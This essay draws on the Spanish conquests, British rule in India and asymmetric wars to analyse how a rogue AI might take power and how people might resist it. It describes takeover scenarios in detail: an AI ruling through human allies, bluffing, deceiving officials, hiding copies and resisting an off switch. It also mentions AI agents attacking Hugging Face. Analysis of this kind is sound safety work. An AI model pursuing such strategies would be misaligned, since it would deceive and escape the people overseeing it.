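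The timing of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had reached the capital and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox had a significant effect. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo noted that the disease also ravaged Cortés's allies, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan were still numerous and determined at the end. Barnett's argument is stronger for Peru. Smallpox apparently killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war. Without the disease, Pizarro would probably have met a united empire.

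Kokotajlo at first conceded a caveat, that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". Before reading further, he recorded predictions, including an 80 per cent chance that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease. He decided afterwards that Cortés's chance was definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. After reading three histories he withdrew the caveat, and he has since written that Barnett's criticism "seems to have been pretty wrong".

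This was a good way to test an opinion, but Kokotajlo marked his own answers, using a history from the 1840s by William Prescott. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that try to get away from Prescott's tale of brave Europeans overcoming hordes. Dyck describes the newer historians as turning away from explanations based on either technology or disease and asking how so many different people came to fight on the same side, so they don't simply side with Barnett.

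Disease may have mattered more after the victories than during them. Kokotajlo suggested that it could have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region once Tenochtitlan had fallen. Those allies were dying in great numbers while more settlers kept arriving. An AI would be immune to disease, so a pandemic could add to its advantage. But if it still relied on human soldiers and technicians, the pandemic would kill them too.

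### An army of allies

In both Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards could not have won without indigenous people who had their own reasons to fight, though the evidence for Peru is thinner. The ethnologist Oberem writes that Peru could not have been conquered so quickly without the ethnic groups that sided with the Spaniards. Some wanted to escape Inca rule, and others wanted help against one of the two factions in the civil war. *Los Chachapoyas y Cañares de Chiara (Huamanga), aliados de España* describes subject peoples who shuddered with hatred at the words "Inca" and "Cuzco". Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, collects early records of the help that the Cañari and Chachapoya gave Pizarro.

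Archaeologists have examined bones from two cemeteries near Lima that may preserve evidence of this fighting. The people died at about the time of Manco's rebellion, when another Inca army attacked Lima. Bower reports in *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* that guns and steel weapons killed some of them. But maces, clubs and other Inca weapons probably caused many of the injuries, according to Current World Archaeology's *Incas under fire*. Indigenous allies of the Spaniards may have used these weapons, though the Spaniards could also have borrowed them. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, takes the findings as a sign that native fighters may have played quite a large part in the conquest.

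It is not clear whether the Spaniards were using their local allies or being used by them. Dyck notes that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often forged the alliances themselves. According to a HistoryNet review, Restall portrays Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. Kokotajlo wondered why no ambitious local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions and ended up in control. The Tlaxcaltecs did something close to this in 1521, when they used Spanish horses and ships to destroy their oldest enemy.

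The Spaniards' indigenous allies misjudged what would follow the conquest. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had good reason to expect something similar from the Spaniards, who instead began to impose direct rule. Tlaxcala bargained for partial autonomy and kept it for the rest of the century. The Cañari also pursued their own interests and later used their alliance to negotiate with Spain, according to *Enamorados de nuestra nación* (2023). Other allies turned against the Spaniards. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped them fight neighbouring peoples, then rebelled twice and lost.

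### People with AI advisers

Kokotajlo draws his main lesson for AI from these alliances. He suggests imagining humans fighting "humans-with-AI-advisers" instead of robots fighting humans. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end of the conflict the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. They then use the people who obey them to subdue the people who don't. He said in 2020 that an AI takeover would realistically be "mostly not military".

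No single step in such a takeover has to look like surrender. Suppose two governments are at war and one lets an AI plan its supply lines, pilot its drones and draft its propaganda. That government starts to win, so its generals give the AI more to do. Officials from the losing side switch sides and learn to work with the same system. After several rounds, nobody in the winning government can run the army or the treasury without the AI, and a minister who rejects its advice looks reckless. The AI doesn't need robots, because human soldiers act on its advice. That advice would only have to be somewhat better than the enemy's, as Spanish weapons and tactics were somewhat better than those of the Aztecs and Incas.

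The AI could also bluff. Cortés claimed to speak for a powerful king who would send more men, but the next Spaniards to arrive had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo imagines an AI telling people, perhaps truthfully, that every later AI will make the same recommendations, so they must either accept this AI or do without AI altogether.

This version is more plausible than a robot uprising while robots are scarce, and it directly threatens human coordination. A population of billions would have little advantage if half of them fought for the AI, believing its side was their own. But people can also abandon an alliance, as tens of thousands of warriors did in June 1521, and an AI that depended on human allies would be in serious trouble if they left at the wrong moment.

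They would have to leave while the invaders could still be thrown out. A reader argued that Spain took centuries to gain real control, and Kokotajlo replied that the "window of opportunity" for throwing the invaders out is what matters. Once it closes, people have lost, even if the worst consequences take another hundred years to arrive. In Peru the window stayed open for some time, since Manco nearly retook Cusco three and a half years after Cajamarca. By 1537 the Spaniards had reinforcements and he had lost his best chance.

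### Where the comparison breaks down

The conquistadors could live off local food. The garrison at Cusco raided nearby fields when its food ran low, and Cortés's men recovered from defeat in Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans fed them. An AI needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, which it can't gather from the countryside. After a defeat it would need a similar refuge, such as a government or company willing to shelter its servers and keep them running. People who wanted to overpower it would have to deny it that refuge, which would be difficult if the world's governments were hostile to each other.

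Despite his losses, Cortés had about twice as many Spaniards at the final siege as when he landed, because newcomers kept joining him by sea, though they took weeks or months to arrive. An AI with spare hardware could replace a lost copy in minutes, so destroying copies would achieve little until people captured the hardware, after which the AI could not replace them.

The Spaniards also found enemies of the Aztecs and Incas ready to join them. Many states and populations today have rivals or grievances, and some might accept an AI's help against a neighbour. They would have less reason to trust it than the Tlaxcaltecs had to trust Cortés, who was human and wanted familiar things such as gold and land. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* extends the comparison but acknowledges that it assumes the AIs are hostile and that several of them compete. Either assumption may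 prove false.

Political division can protect people as well as weaken them. In a comment on *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a critic of Kokotajlo's points out that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were already fragmented and therefore more resilient. The Maya had no single emperor to kidnap and no capital whose fall would end the war. A country that runs its grid, police and payments through one system more closely resembles the Inca empire in this respect, because an AI that seized that system could give orders everywhere at once.

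## British rule in India

The British in India mostly took over governments that already worked, whereas the Spaniards brought down two empires in a few years and then spent decades building their own government. A London trading company began the takeover in the 1750s, the British state replaced the company in 1858, and Britain left in 1947. Britain never had enough of its own people in India to hold the country by force alone. Indians collected the taxes, kept the records and made up most of the army, so British rule was always vulnerable to their refusal to continue.

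### How a company acquired a province

In the 1750s the East India Company was one of several European firms trading in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal Empire. The province's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it and then set out to replace the nawab.

Clive met the nawab's army at Plassey on 23 June 1757 with about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them sepoys, Indian soldiers in the Company's pay. The nawab had about 50,000 men, but his commander-in-chief, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to betray him in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who had great influence over Mughal finances, backed the plot, and a merchant named Omichund helped to negotiate it. During the battle a cannonball killed the nawab's artillery chief, one of his few reliable commanders. Mir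 Jafar's troops stood and watched, and the nawab's army collapsed. Fewer than 30 of the Company's men died.

The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million, and Clive made £234,000 personally. The Company installed Mir Jafar as nawab and told him what to do. Mir Qasim, a later nawab whom the Company had also installed, rebelled in 1763, as Manco Inca had against Pizarro, and the Mughal emperor joined him. They lost, and in 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring regions.

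This right was worth more to the Company than victory in battle, because it could now pay its sepoys out of Indian taxes and use them to conquer more territory to tax. Indians were therefore funding the army that subdued them. Nogues-Marco's *Measuring Colonial Extraction* uses the Company's budgets to estimate how much wealth Britain drained from India between 1757 and 1858. It treats land taxes and spending on the army and civil administration as two of the main channels.

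The East India Company took over much of the Indian subcontinent, although Katja Grace is right that companies have not taken over the world. Its greatest advantage at Plassey was an agreement with Mir Jafar, a general in the opposing army. An AI with money and access to officials' messages could look for a general willing to make a similar deal, and a government that let it assess and collect taxes would be giving it a way to pay soldiers.

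### One official for 300,000 people

The census of 1901 counted about 294 million people in India. The Indian Civil Service, which ran the administration, had about a thousand members, nearly all of them British. That is one for every 300,000 people. Britain also kept some 75,000 of its own soldiers there, or one for every 4,000 people, alongside about 150,000 Indian soldiers. Hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, constables and village officials did the daily work of government, and princes who accepted British supremacy ruled about a fifth of the population.

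A British district officer might be responsible for a million people. He relied on Indian subordinates to tell him what was happening and to carry his orders to the villages. A clerk who refused to cooperate alone would lose his salary and pension, and someone else would take the job. If a million people had refused at once, they could have ended British rule in weeks, but each had to believe the others would refuse too.

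### The rebellion of 1857

The Company's army was the first part of this system to break down. In 1857 it had 232,000 Indian and 45,000 British soldiers, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The 2nd Gurkhas at Delhi-1857* (2020), though other counts put the Indian soldiers above 300,000. The soldiers belonged to three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The Bengal army was the largest, with about 135,000 Indians and 24,000 British, or 137,571 and 21,432 according to FIBIS's *Indian Mutiny*.

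That spring a rumour spread among the Bengal sepoys that the cartridges for a new rifle, which they had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat. Cow fat would have defiled Hindus, and pig fat Muslims. On 10 May the garrison at Meerut mutinied. The rebels took Delhi the next day and proclaimed the 81-year-old Mughal ruler emperor of Hindustan. Mutinies followed across northern India, and in some regions landlords and peasants joined in.

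Most of the Bengal army's Indian soldiers mutinied, according to *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001). About 30,000 stayed loyal, by Weapons and Warfare's estimate. That leaves as many as 105,000 others, but fewer fought because British officers disarmed or disbanded some regiments before they could rebel.

Rikhye (2002), in *India*, finds that only two battalions outside the Bengal army joined the rebellion. He counts about 59,000 loyal soldiers in the Madras army, 37,000 in the Bombay army, 80,000 in the Punjab and 10,000 from Nepal. On these figures, far more Indian and Nepalese soldiers served the British than fought against them.

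The rebellion spread quickly through the Bengal army because its sepoys came largely from high-caste families in the same few regions, so a grievance in one regiment was soon shared by the others. The Madras and Bombay armies recruited different people from other regions, so the rebellion did not spread to them. David concludes that the essential cause was discontent over conditions of service in the Bengal army, and that religion was secondary. If so, soldiers in Madras had little reason to risk their lives by joining.

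The rebels also had no programme that could hold a wider alliance together. Dasgupta (2007), in *The Rebel Army in 1857*, describes the sepoys' resistance as largely unplanned and often unrepresentative of the classes and castes they came from. Weapons and Warfare argues instead that the rebels had a concerted plan and had been in touch long before the cartridges appeared. They did not win over the rulers of the large princely states, whom the governor-general, Lord Canning, called "breakwaters in a storm". The Sikh princes of the Punjab, which the Company had annexed only eight years earlier, sent soldiers to help put down the rebellion.

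The British also had the telegraph. Operators in Delhi warned the Punjab before the rebels reached their office, and officers in Lahore used the warning to disarm their sepoys on 13 May. An AI that ran the telephone network could send warnings like this everywhere, and could stop people rebelling against it from using the network.

The British recaptured Delhi in September 1857 and defeated the last large rebel force in June 1858. About 6,000 British people died. Perhaps 800,000 Indians died in the fighting and reprisals and in the famines and epidemics that came with them.

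### An army designed not to rebel

Britain abolished the Company's government in 1858 and then rebuilt the army so that Indian soldiers could not threaten British rule again. In July 1859 an MP told the House of Commons that a commission had proposed a force of 190,000 sepoys and 80,000 Europeans, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Before the rebellion, the Bengal army had one British soldier for every five or six Indians. Afterwards, the government set the proportion at one British soldier to two Indians in Bengal and one to three in Madras and Bombay, counting only cavalry and infantry. The ratio for the whole army in India was still 1 to 2.4 in 1930, according to Hansard.

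The British kept the artillery in European hands. They stationed European troops at key points and balanced Indian units against each other so that they would be unlikely to unite, as Tutorialspoint's *Modern Indian History Change in Army* explains. They also recruited more heavily in the Punjab and Nepal, which had supported them during the mutiny of 1857. No mutiny came close to that scale for almost ninety years.

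A failed rebellion can therefore leave the rulers better protected than before. An AI that survived a mutiny among its human soldiers would study it too, and could reorganise the soldiers or watch them more closely. But the British always needed Indian soldiers, because there were too few British in India and a larger garrison from Britain would have cost too much. An AI with enough robots could do without human soldiers.

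### Refusing to cooperate

In 1909 Mohandas Gandhi concluded from the way Britain ruled that "the English have not taken India; we have given it to them." In 1920 he and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, asked Indians to take the country back by withdrawing from British institutions. Lawyers left the courts, students left government schools, and shoppers boycotted foreign cloth, whose imports fell by nearly half in a year. Gandhi promised that this would bring self-rule within twelve months.

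But few soldiers, policemen or officials resigned, and the government kept functioning. Gandhi had held back his strongest measure, a refusal to pay taxes, and was preparing to try it in one district. Then, in February 1922, a crowd at Chauri Chaura burned a police station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi called off the whole campaign, which dismayed many of his colleagues.

The Quit India campaign of 1942 was much closer to a revolt. Japan had conquered Burma and the British were expecting an invasion. In August, Congress demanded that they leave immediately, and the police arrested its leaders the next morning. Without leaders to restrain them, crowds tore up railway lines, cut telegraph wires and attacked hundreds of stations and post offices. The viceroy described it to Churchill as the most serious rebellion since 1857. Britain used more than fifty battalions to suppress it and crushed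 most of it within about two months. More than two million Indians volunteered for the army during the war, so the government had no shortage of men.

By 1946 that was changing. The British had tried officers of the Indian National Army, a force of captured Indian soldiers who had fought on Japan's side, and large crowds supported the accused. On 18 February sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over bad food and racist treatment. Within days about 20,000 men on 78 ships and in 20 shore bases had joined, and workers in Bombay struck in sympathy. The sailors surrendered on 23 February after nationalist leaders, who expected to need a disciplined navy soon, urged them to.

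Britain was exhausted after the Second World War. It had borrowed heavily to fight, including more than £1 billion from India, and its conscripts wanted to go home. It had almost stopped recruiting British officials for India, and about half the Indian Civil Service was now Indian. Lord Wavell, the viceroy, told London in 1946 that he could not expect to govern beyond the spring of 1948. Britain left in August 1947, amid the violence of partition.

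### What made Britain leave

Historians disagree about how much each of these events mattered. R. C. Majumdar thought the trials of 1945 and the public's reaction to them probably had the greatest influence, because they showed Britain that it could no longer rely on Indian soldiers. The Marxist writer R. Palme Dutt gave the naval mutiny a leading role, noting that London announced a mission to negotiate India's future the day after the mutiny began. Bipan Chandra and colleagues replied that the cabinet had decided to send that mission in January, weeks before the sailors struck. They argue that the long mass movement, including the campaigns of 1920 and 1942, wore away the loyalty of the Indians on whom the government relied.

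B. R. Tomlinson argues in *The Political Economy of the Raj 1914–1947* that British rule ended because of short-term decisions by British governments, which were under pressure from the financial and political problems of ruling India.

These explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Refusal had hurt the British before, but each time they had found replacements. In 1857 they replaced Bengal sepoys with Punjabis and men from Britain, and in 1942 they had a wartime army at hand. In 1946 they doubted their Indian soldiers and had no money or men to replace them. A strike by about 20,000 sailors therefore probably worried them more that year than it would have in 1920.

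### If machines fill the posts

A clerk who refuses to work has power over an employer only while the clerk is hard to replace. With AI, the employer could use a machine that never strikes.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this the basis of a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* about how people could lose control without a fight. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. We tend to overlook this dependence, they write, "because we have never seen its absence".

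Governments depend on people for taxes, security and the administration of law. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. It also has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, who might overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse an order. Human officials and judges also use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems earn most of the income, police the streets and decide court cases, all of these restraints weaken together, even if people can still vote.

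Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, as a partial preview of a state that lives on the earnings of AI systems. Rentier governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, but they still need people. In 1978 striking oil workers in Iran cut off much of the state's income, and the Shah fell within months. A state that lived on AI earnings would need only the people who kept the machines running, until robots could do that too.

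Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fear a rival with autonomous ones. Attempts to protect people can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job, its citizens come to depend on that income just as the government stops needing them. The authors think this could end with humanity permanently "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and possibly extinct.

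People would probably lose different kinds of leverage at different times. AI systems are already good at office work, but capable robots are still scarce, so clerks would become replaceable well before soldiers and repair crews. The main danger to the British in India was always disloyal soldiers rather than clerks who refused to work. People might therefore keep their strongest leverage longest. They could still find it harder to use, because software that has taken over the clerks' work can also read the soldiers' messages and identify those planning to disobey.

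### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how AI could help a few people seize power, accepts much of this but doubts that it would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, argues that people who own capital would still earn income from it after wages disappeared, and could have AI systems invest it for them. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers. If AI reliably did what they wanted, it would warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people. He guesses that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, is about ten times less likely to disempower all humans than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is to occur.

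Kulveit has answered that people with formal power often lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say over them. In the same way, AI systems working for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests while the minister's approval becomes a formality.

One reader objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. By this argument, an AI would probably have to defeat some governments openly before others surrendered, which would give people a chance to fight.

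Much of the disagreement matters less than it seems for ordinary people facing a rogue AI, because Davidson agrees that they could lose their influence over the state. He expects a small elite to keep control because he assumes that its AI is aligned, but a rogue AI is by definition misaligned. Such an AI might need to deceive or replace only a few dozen people to take over a government that could run without anyone else's consent.

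Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that these scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition from the people losing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the feedback between institutions always makes matters worse, but during past technological changes people also organised, resisted and changed direction. They may do so early, because they act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to replace people could set off a major conflict before it has done so.

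Humans would have a better chance in an early conflict, while the AI or its owners still needed soldiers, technicians and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to make it less effective over time. Neither paper shows that people would recognise the right moment and act on it together. The sepoys rebelled in 1857, when the British were badly outnumbered and needed them, but they did so over a rumour that may have been largely false. Most of India did not join the rebellion, and it failed.

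## Vietnam, Afghanistan and other wars the stronger side lost

Several poorly armed populations have outlasted far stronger armies, and their wars are the best historical evidence that people could overpower an AI. In most of these wars, the stronger side still had plenty of soldiers and weapons when it left, but no longer thought the fight was worth continuing. An AI would have to decide the same, or people would have to beat it some other way.

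### How often the weaker side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied nearly two centuries of lopsided wars. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only the wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. The measure ignores weapons and money, so the real gap was often wider.

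Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them, but it won less often in each successive period.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Fought with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

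The last column comes from Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article, which covers fewer wars and in which he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. A stalemate would leave an AI with whatever it held, so people trying to overpower it have a worse chance than the table implies. The table also stops before the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which the book's period figures exclude because the new period had barely begun.

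Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy explains the results better than strength does. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy their capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will. Guerrillas do this by avoiding battle and wearing soldiers down, and a powerful state does it by bombing cities or by killing and imprisoning civilians, which he calls barbarism. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides chose the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they chose opposite approaches. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7, and delay hurts a government that has promised its public a quick victory.

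The correlation is strong, but it can't explain most of the rise after 1950. Only eight of the article's 36 wars between 1950 and 1998 involved opposite strategies. Even if the weaker side won all eight, most of its victories in that period came in other wars. The book considers nationalism, cheap modern rifles and Cold War sponsors, which are all plausible reasons for the rise.

### Why the stronger side gives up

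An older explanation focuses on what each side has at stake. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, pointed out that France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, but lost the northern half of Vietnam to nationalist forces in 1954, when it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there. The decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3 per cent of those soldiers. France could have raised another army, but its government no longer had the political support to send one.

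In Mack's account, an occupied population fights a total war because losing means living under foreign rule, while the occupying power fights a limited one because guerrillas can't invade it. The occupying power's citizens therefore weigh the war against other things they want, such as lower taxes and their sons' return. Each soldier the guerrillas kill is a small military loss, but it adds to the debate at home about whether to continue. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's line that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Guerrillas don't have to win battles as long as they survive and keep inflicting losses.

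Arreguín-Toft accepts that governments lose patience, but doubts that strong countries always care less than weak ones about winning. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere, and the Soviet Union also became more determined after it invaded Afghanistan. In his view, domestic opposition becomes decisive only when victory takes much longer than people expected.

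### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times as many soldiers. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the American side was 53 times as strong. American troops won most of the large battles, and he judges that they had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The North cut back its operations and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal.

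American opinion turned sharply against the war after the Tet offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. The attackers suffered heavy losses, but the offensive discredited official promises of victory. The US government refused its generals' request for about 200,000 more troops, although the American force in Vietnam at its peak was only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, while Vietnam's government later put its own military dead at 1.1 million.

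The North Vietnamese also had places to retreat to and powerful allies. They moved men and supplies through Laos and Cambodia, and American leaders would not invade the North for fear of bringing China into the war. The Soviet Union supplied anti-aircraft missiles, and China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to repair railways and man air defences. Guerrillas helped to exhaust the Americans, whose last combat troops left in 1973, but it was regular North Vietnamese divisions, with tanks and other foreign weapons, that captured Saigon two years later and ended the war.

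In Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, within about two months of its first air strikes in October 2001. The Taliban's leaders crossed into Pakistan and rebuilt the movement there, with help from parts of Pakistan's intelligence service. At the height of the war, in 2010 and 2011, about 100,000 American and 40,000 allied soldiers faced perhaps 30,000 full-time Taliban fighters. Nearly 2,500 American service members, more than 50,000 Taliban and other insurgents, and over 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police died in the twenty-year war.

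The United States left Afghanistan because successive presidents could no longer say what staying would achieve, not because its losses had become unbearable. American deaths had fallen to roughly 10 to 25 a year after 2014. This supports Mack's emphasis on stakes, since even small losses are hard to justify for something voters have stopped caring about.

The Afghan government collapsed quickly because it depended on the United States. It had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but foreign contractors maintained its aircraft, and much of the air force stopped flying when the contractors left. Governors and commanders made deals with the Taliban or went home, and Kabul fell on 15 August 2021.

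Outside help was important in both wars, but it may not be essential. Arreguín-Toft found that even without outside support short of troops, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite strategies as when they used the same one.

### Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1804

Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony. About 500,000 enslaved people lived there in 1789, alongside some 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. In August 1791, enslaved workers in the north rose up and burned hundreds of plantations. Two years later, when France was also at war with Britain and Spain, the French commissioners abolished slavery to win over the rebels. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been fighting for Spain, joined the French in 1794 and was governing the whole colony by 1801.

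Napoleon then sent an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc, to take back control. About 20,000 men landed in early 1802. Within three months they held the ports, and the main Black generals had surrendered. Then yellow fever struck. By autumn Leclerc had only a few thousand men fit to fight, and news had arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its Caribbean colonies. Black and mixed-race officers serving under him defected with their troops. Leclerc died of the fever in November. The last French forces surrendered a year later, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

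Yellow fever probably killed more French soldiers than the rebels did. It had also killed thousands of the British troops who tried to seize the colony between 1793 and 1798, while most residents had caught it young and were immune. But yellow fever doesn't fully explain the French defeat, because Guadeloupe had it too and the French still reimposed slavery there in 1802. Saint-Domingue had a far larger population, including tens of thousands of people with guns and ten years' experience of war. Their numbers didn't stop Leclerc in the spring of 1802, but he could never disarm the countryside, and the officers had a new army available as soon as they changed sides.

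The wars in Europe helped at two points. The first was in 1793, when they led the commissioners to abolish slavery. The second was in 1803. Leclerc's expedition had crossed the Atlantic only because Britain and France were briefly at peace, and when they resumed fighting that May, the Royal Navy cut off the remaining French troops. The French were already losing by then. The European war shortened the conflict and made another invasion much harder, but fever and defections had weakened the French more.

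Leclerc wrote to Napoleon that he would have to kill all the Black people in the mountains except young children, and Leclerc's successor drowned prisoners in large numbers. This terror united the population against France. France also needed workers to grow sugar in the colony. An AI with its own robots would not need human workers, so it would not have that reason to keep people alive.

### Sri Lanka, 2009

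The Tamil Tigers began a war for a separate state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka in 1983. They were unusually strong for an insurgency. They held territory and had artillery, a small navy and a few light aircraft. In 2006, after a ceasefire collapsed, the government set out to destroy them. It greatly enlarged the army, and the navy sank the ships that carried the Tigers' weapons. The Tigers' eastern commander had already broken away with thousands of fighters.

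By early 2009 the army had trapped the remaining Tigers on a strip of coast with about 300,000 civilians. The Tigers shot at people who tried to leave, and the army shelled areas where it had told civilians to shelter. A United Nations panel later said as many as 40,000 civilians might have died, a figure the government disputed. More than 6,000 soldiers died in the final campaign. In May the army killed the Tigers' leader and ended the war.

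The outcome fits Mack's theory, because Sri Lanka's government was fighting at home over its own territory and had nowhere to withdraw to. Mack made the same point about white settler governments in Africa. If a distant ruler abandoned them, they would fight for survival, with almost none of the restraints that had limited the ruler. The Tigers also made the strategic mistake of defending towns and fixed lines against a larger army, which gave up the main advantage of guerrillas.

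### Would an AI give up?

The United States was no less secure at home after it left Saigon. If a rogue AI gave back the power grid, people would probably delete it, so it would be fighting for survival, as Sri Lanka's government was. It would have no bereaved families or elections to worry about, and its copies would not get tired. The guerrillas Mack studied relied on each enemy loss to cause political trouble, and did not expect to destroy the enemy's army. Mack's mechanism would fail against such an AI because losing a robot would cause it no political trouble. People would have to destroy its robots faster than it could replace them.

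Wearing down an AI through losses would be much easier while robots are scarce. An AI could delete a thousand copies of itself without much harm, but a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Its willingness to risk losses would therefore depend on its supply of machines, and an AI with few factories would have to be cautious with the machines it had.

If an AI ruled through people, its soldiers and ministers could tire of a war, as a public can, even if the AI did not. Mack argued that dictatorships can also divide, because factions at the top still fight over resources. Shortly after he finished his article, Portuguese officers weary of long colonial wars in Africa overthrew their country's dictatorship. Copies of an AI might split too. At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. However, there is no evidence that losses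 would divide copies as they divide a government.

Whether the AI needed territory would matter at least as much. An occupying army can either spread out to control a country and be weak everywhere, or concentrate and leave most of the country to the guerrillas. An AI that relied on thousands of miles of power lines, and on distant mines and ports, would have the same problem. If it had a compact, self-sufficient base, it could leave people in the countryside to govern themselves until it needed the land.

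The Vietnamese and the Taliban could not reach the factories and recruiting offices that sustained the American army. People fighting an AI could attack the power stations and data centres it would need, because they already live beside them. However, forests and crowds would protect them less than they protected earlier guerrillas, because cheap drones make it much harder for infantry to hide. An AI that controlled one country might also face enemies abroad willing to arm the resistance, but one that controlled every major government would not.

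Guerrillas also count on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their families within the enemy's reach. In March 1900, after Britain had taken one of their capitals in South Africa, Boer commanders were divided over whether to surrender. Arreguín-Toft writes that their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in choosing guerrilla war. Britain put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. A hostile AI that still needed human workers would have a practical reason to spare them, but we can't assume it would have a moral one.

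The AI could also be the weaker side. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), imagines AI systems fighting as guerrillas inside human states. If people recaptured the grid, hidden copies of the AI might try to wait until people stopped searching for them.

### Making a deal

An opponent fighting for survival may still prefer a deal to a fight, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, whoever wins. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two people who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

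The terms depend on who is likely to win. If the AI instead has a 90 per cent chance, fighting is worth $70 to it, so it will refuse any smaller share. For people, fighting is worth minus $10, which is worse than handing over everything. People would do much better to negotiate while the odds are close. Fearon also assumes that neither side would rather gamble for everything than accept a certain share, and nobody knows whether that would be true of a rogue AI.

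Fearon argues that rational opponents go to war mainly because each side hides its strength and bluffs, or because neither can trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. No such war has happened, and AI benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will continue to think of AIs as docile tools.

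Trust would be harder still if the AI were becoming stronger. People might accept half of the $100 today, but if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent next year, it could then demand at least $70. People who foresaw this might attack immediately. Fearon stresses that growth alone doesn't make war rational, since a rising power could offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But it cannot bind itself to honour them later.

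An off switch illustrates the problem, because an AI that let people install one would then be at their mercy, and people who agreed to do without one would be more at the AI's mercy. The switch also seems impossible to divide. In principle, a lottery can settle who gets an indivisible prize, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts, but the loser has to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

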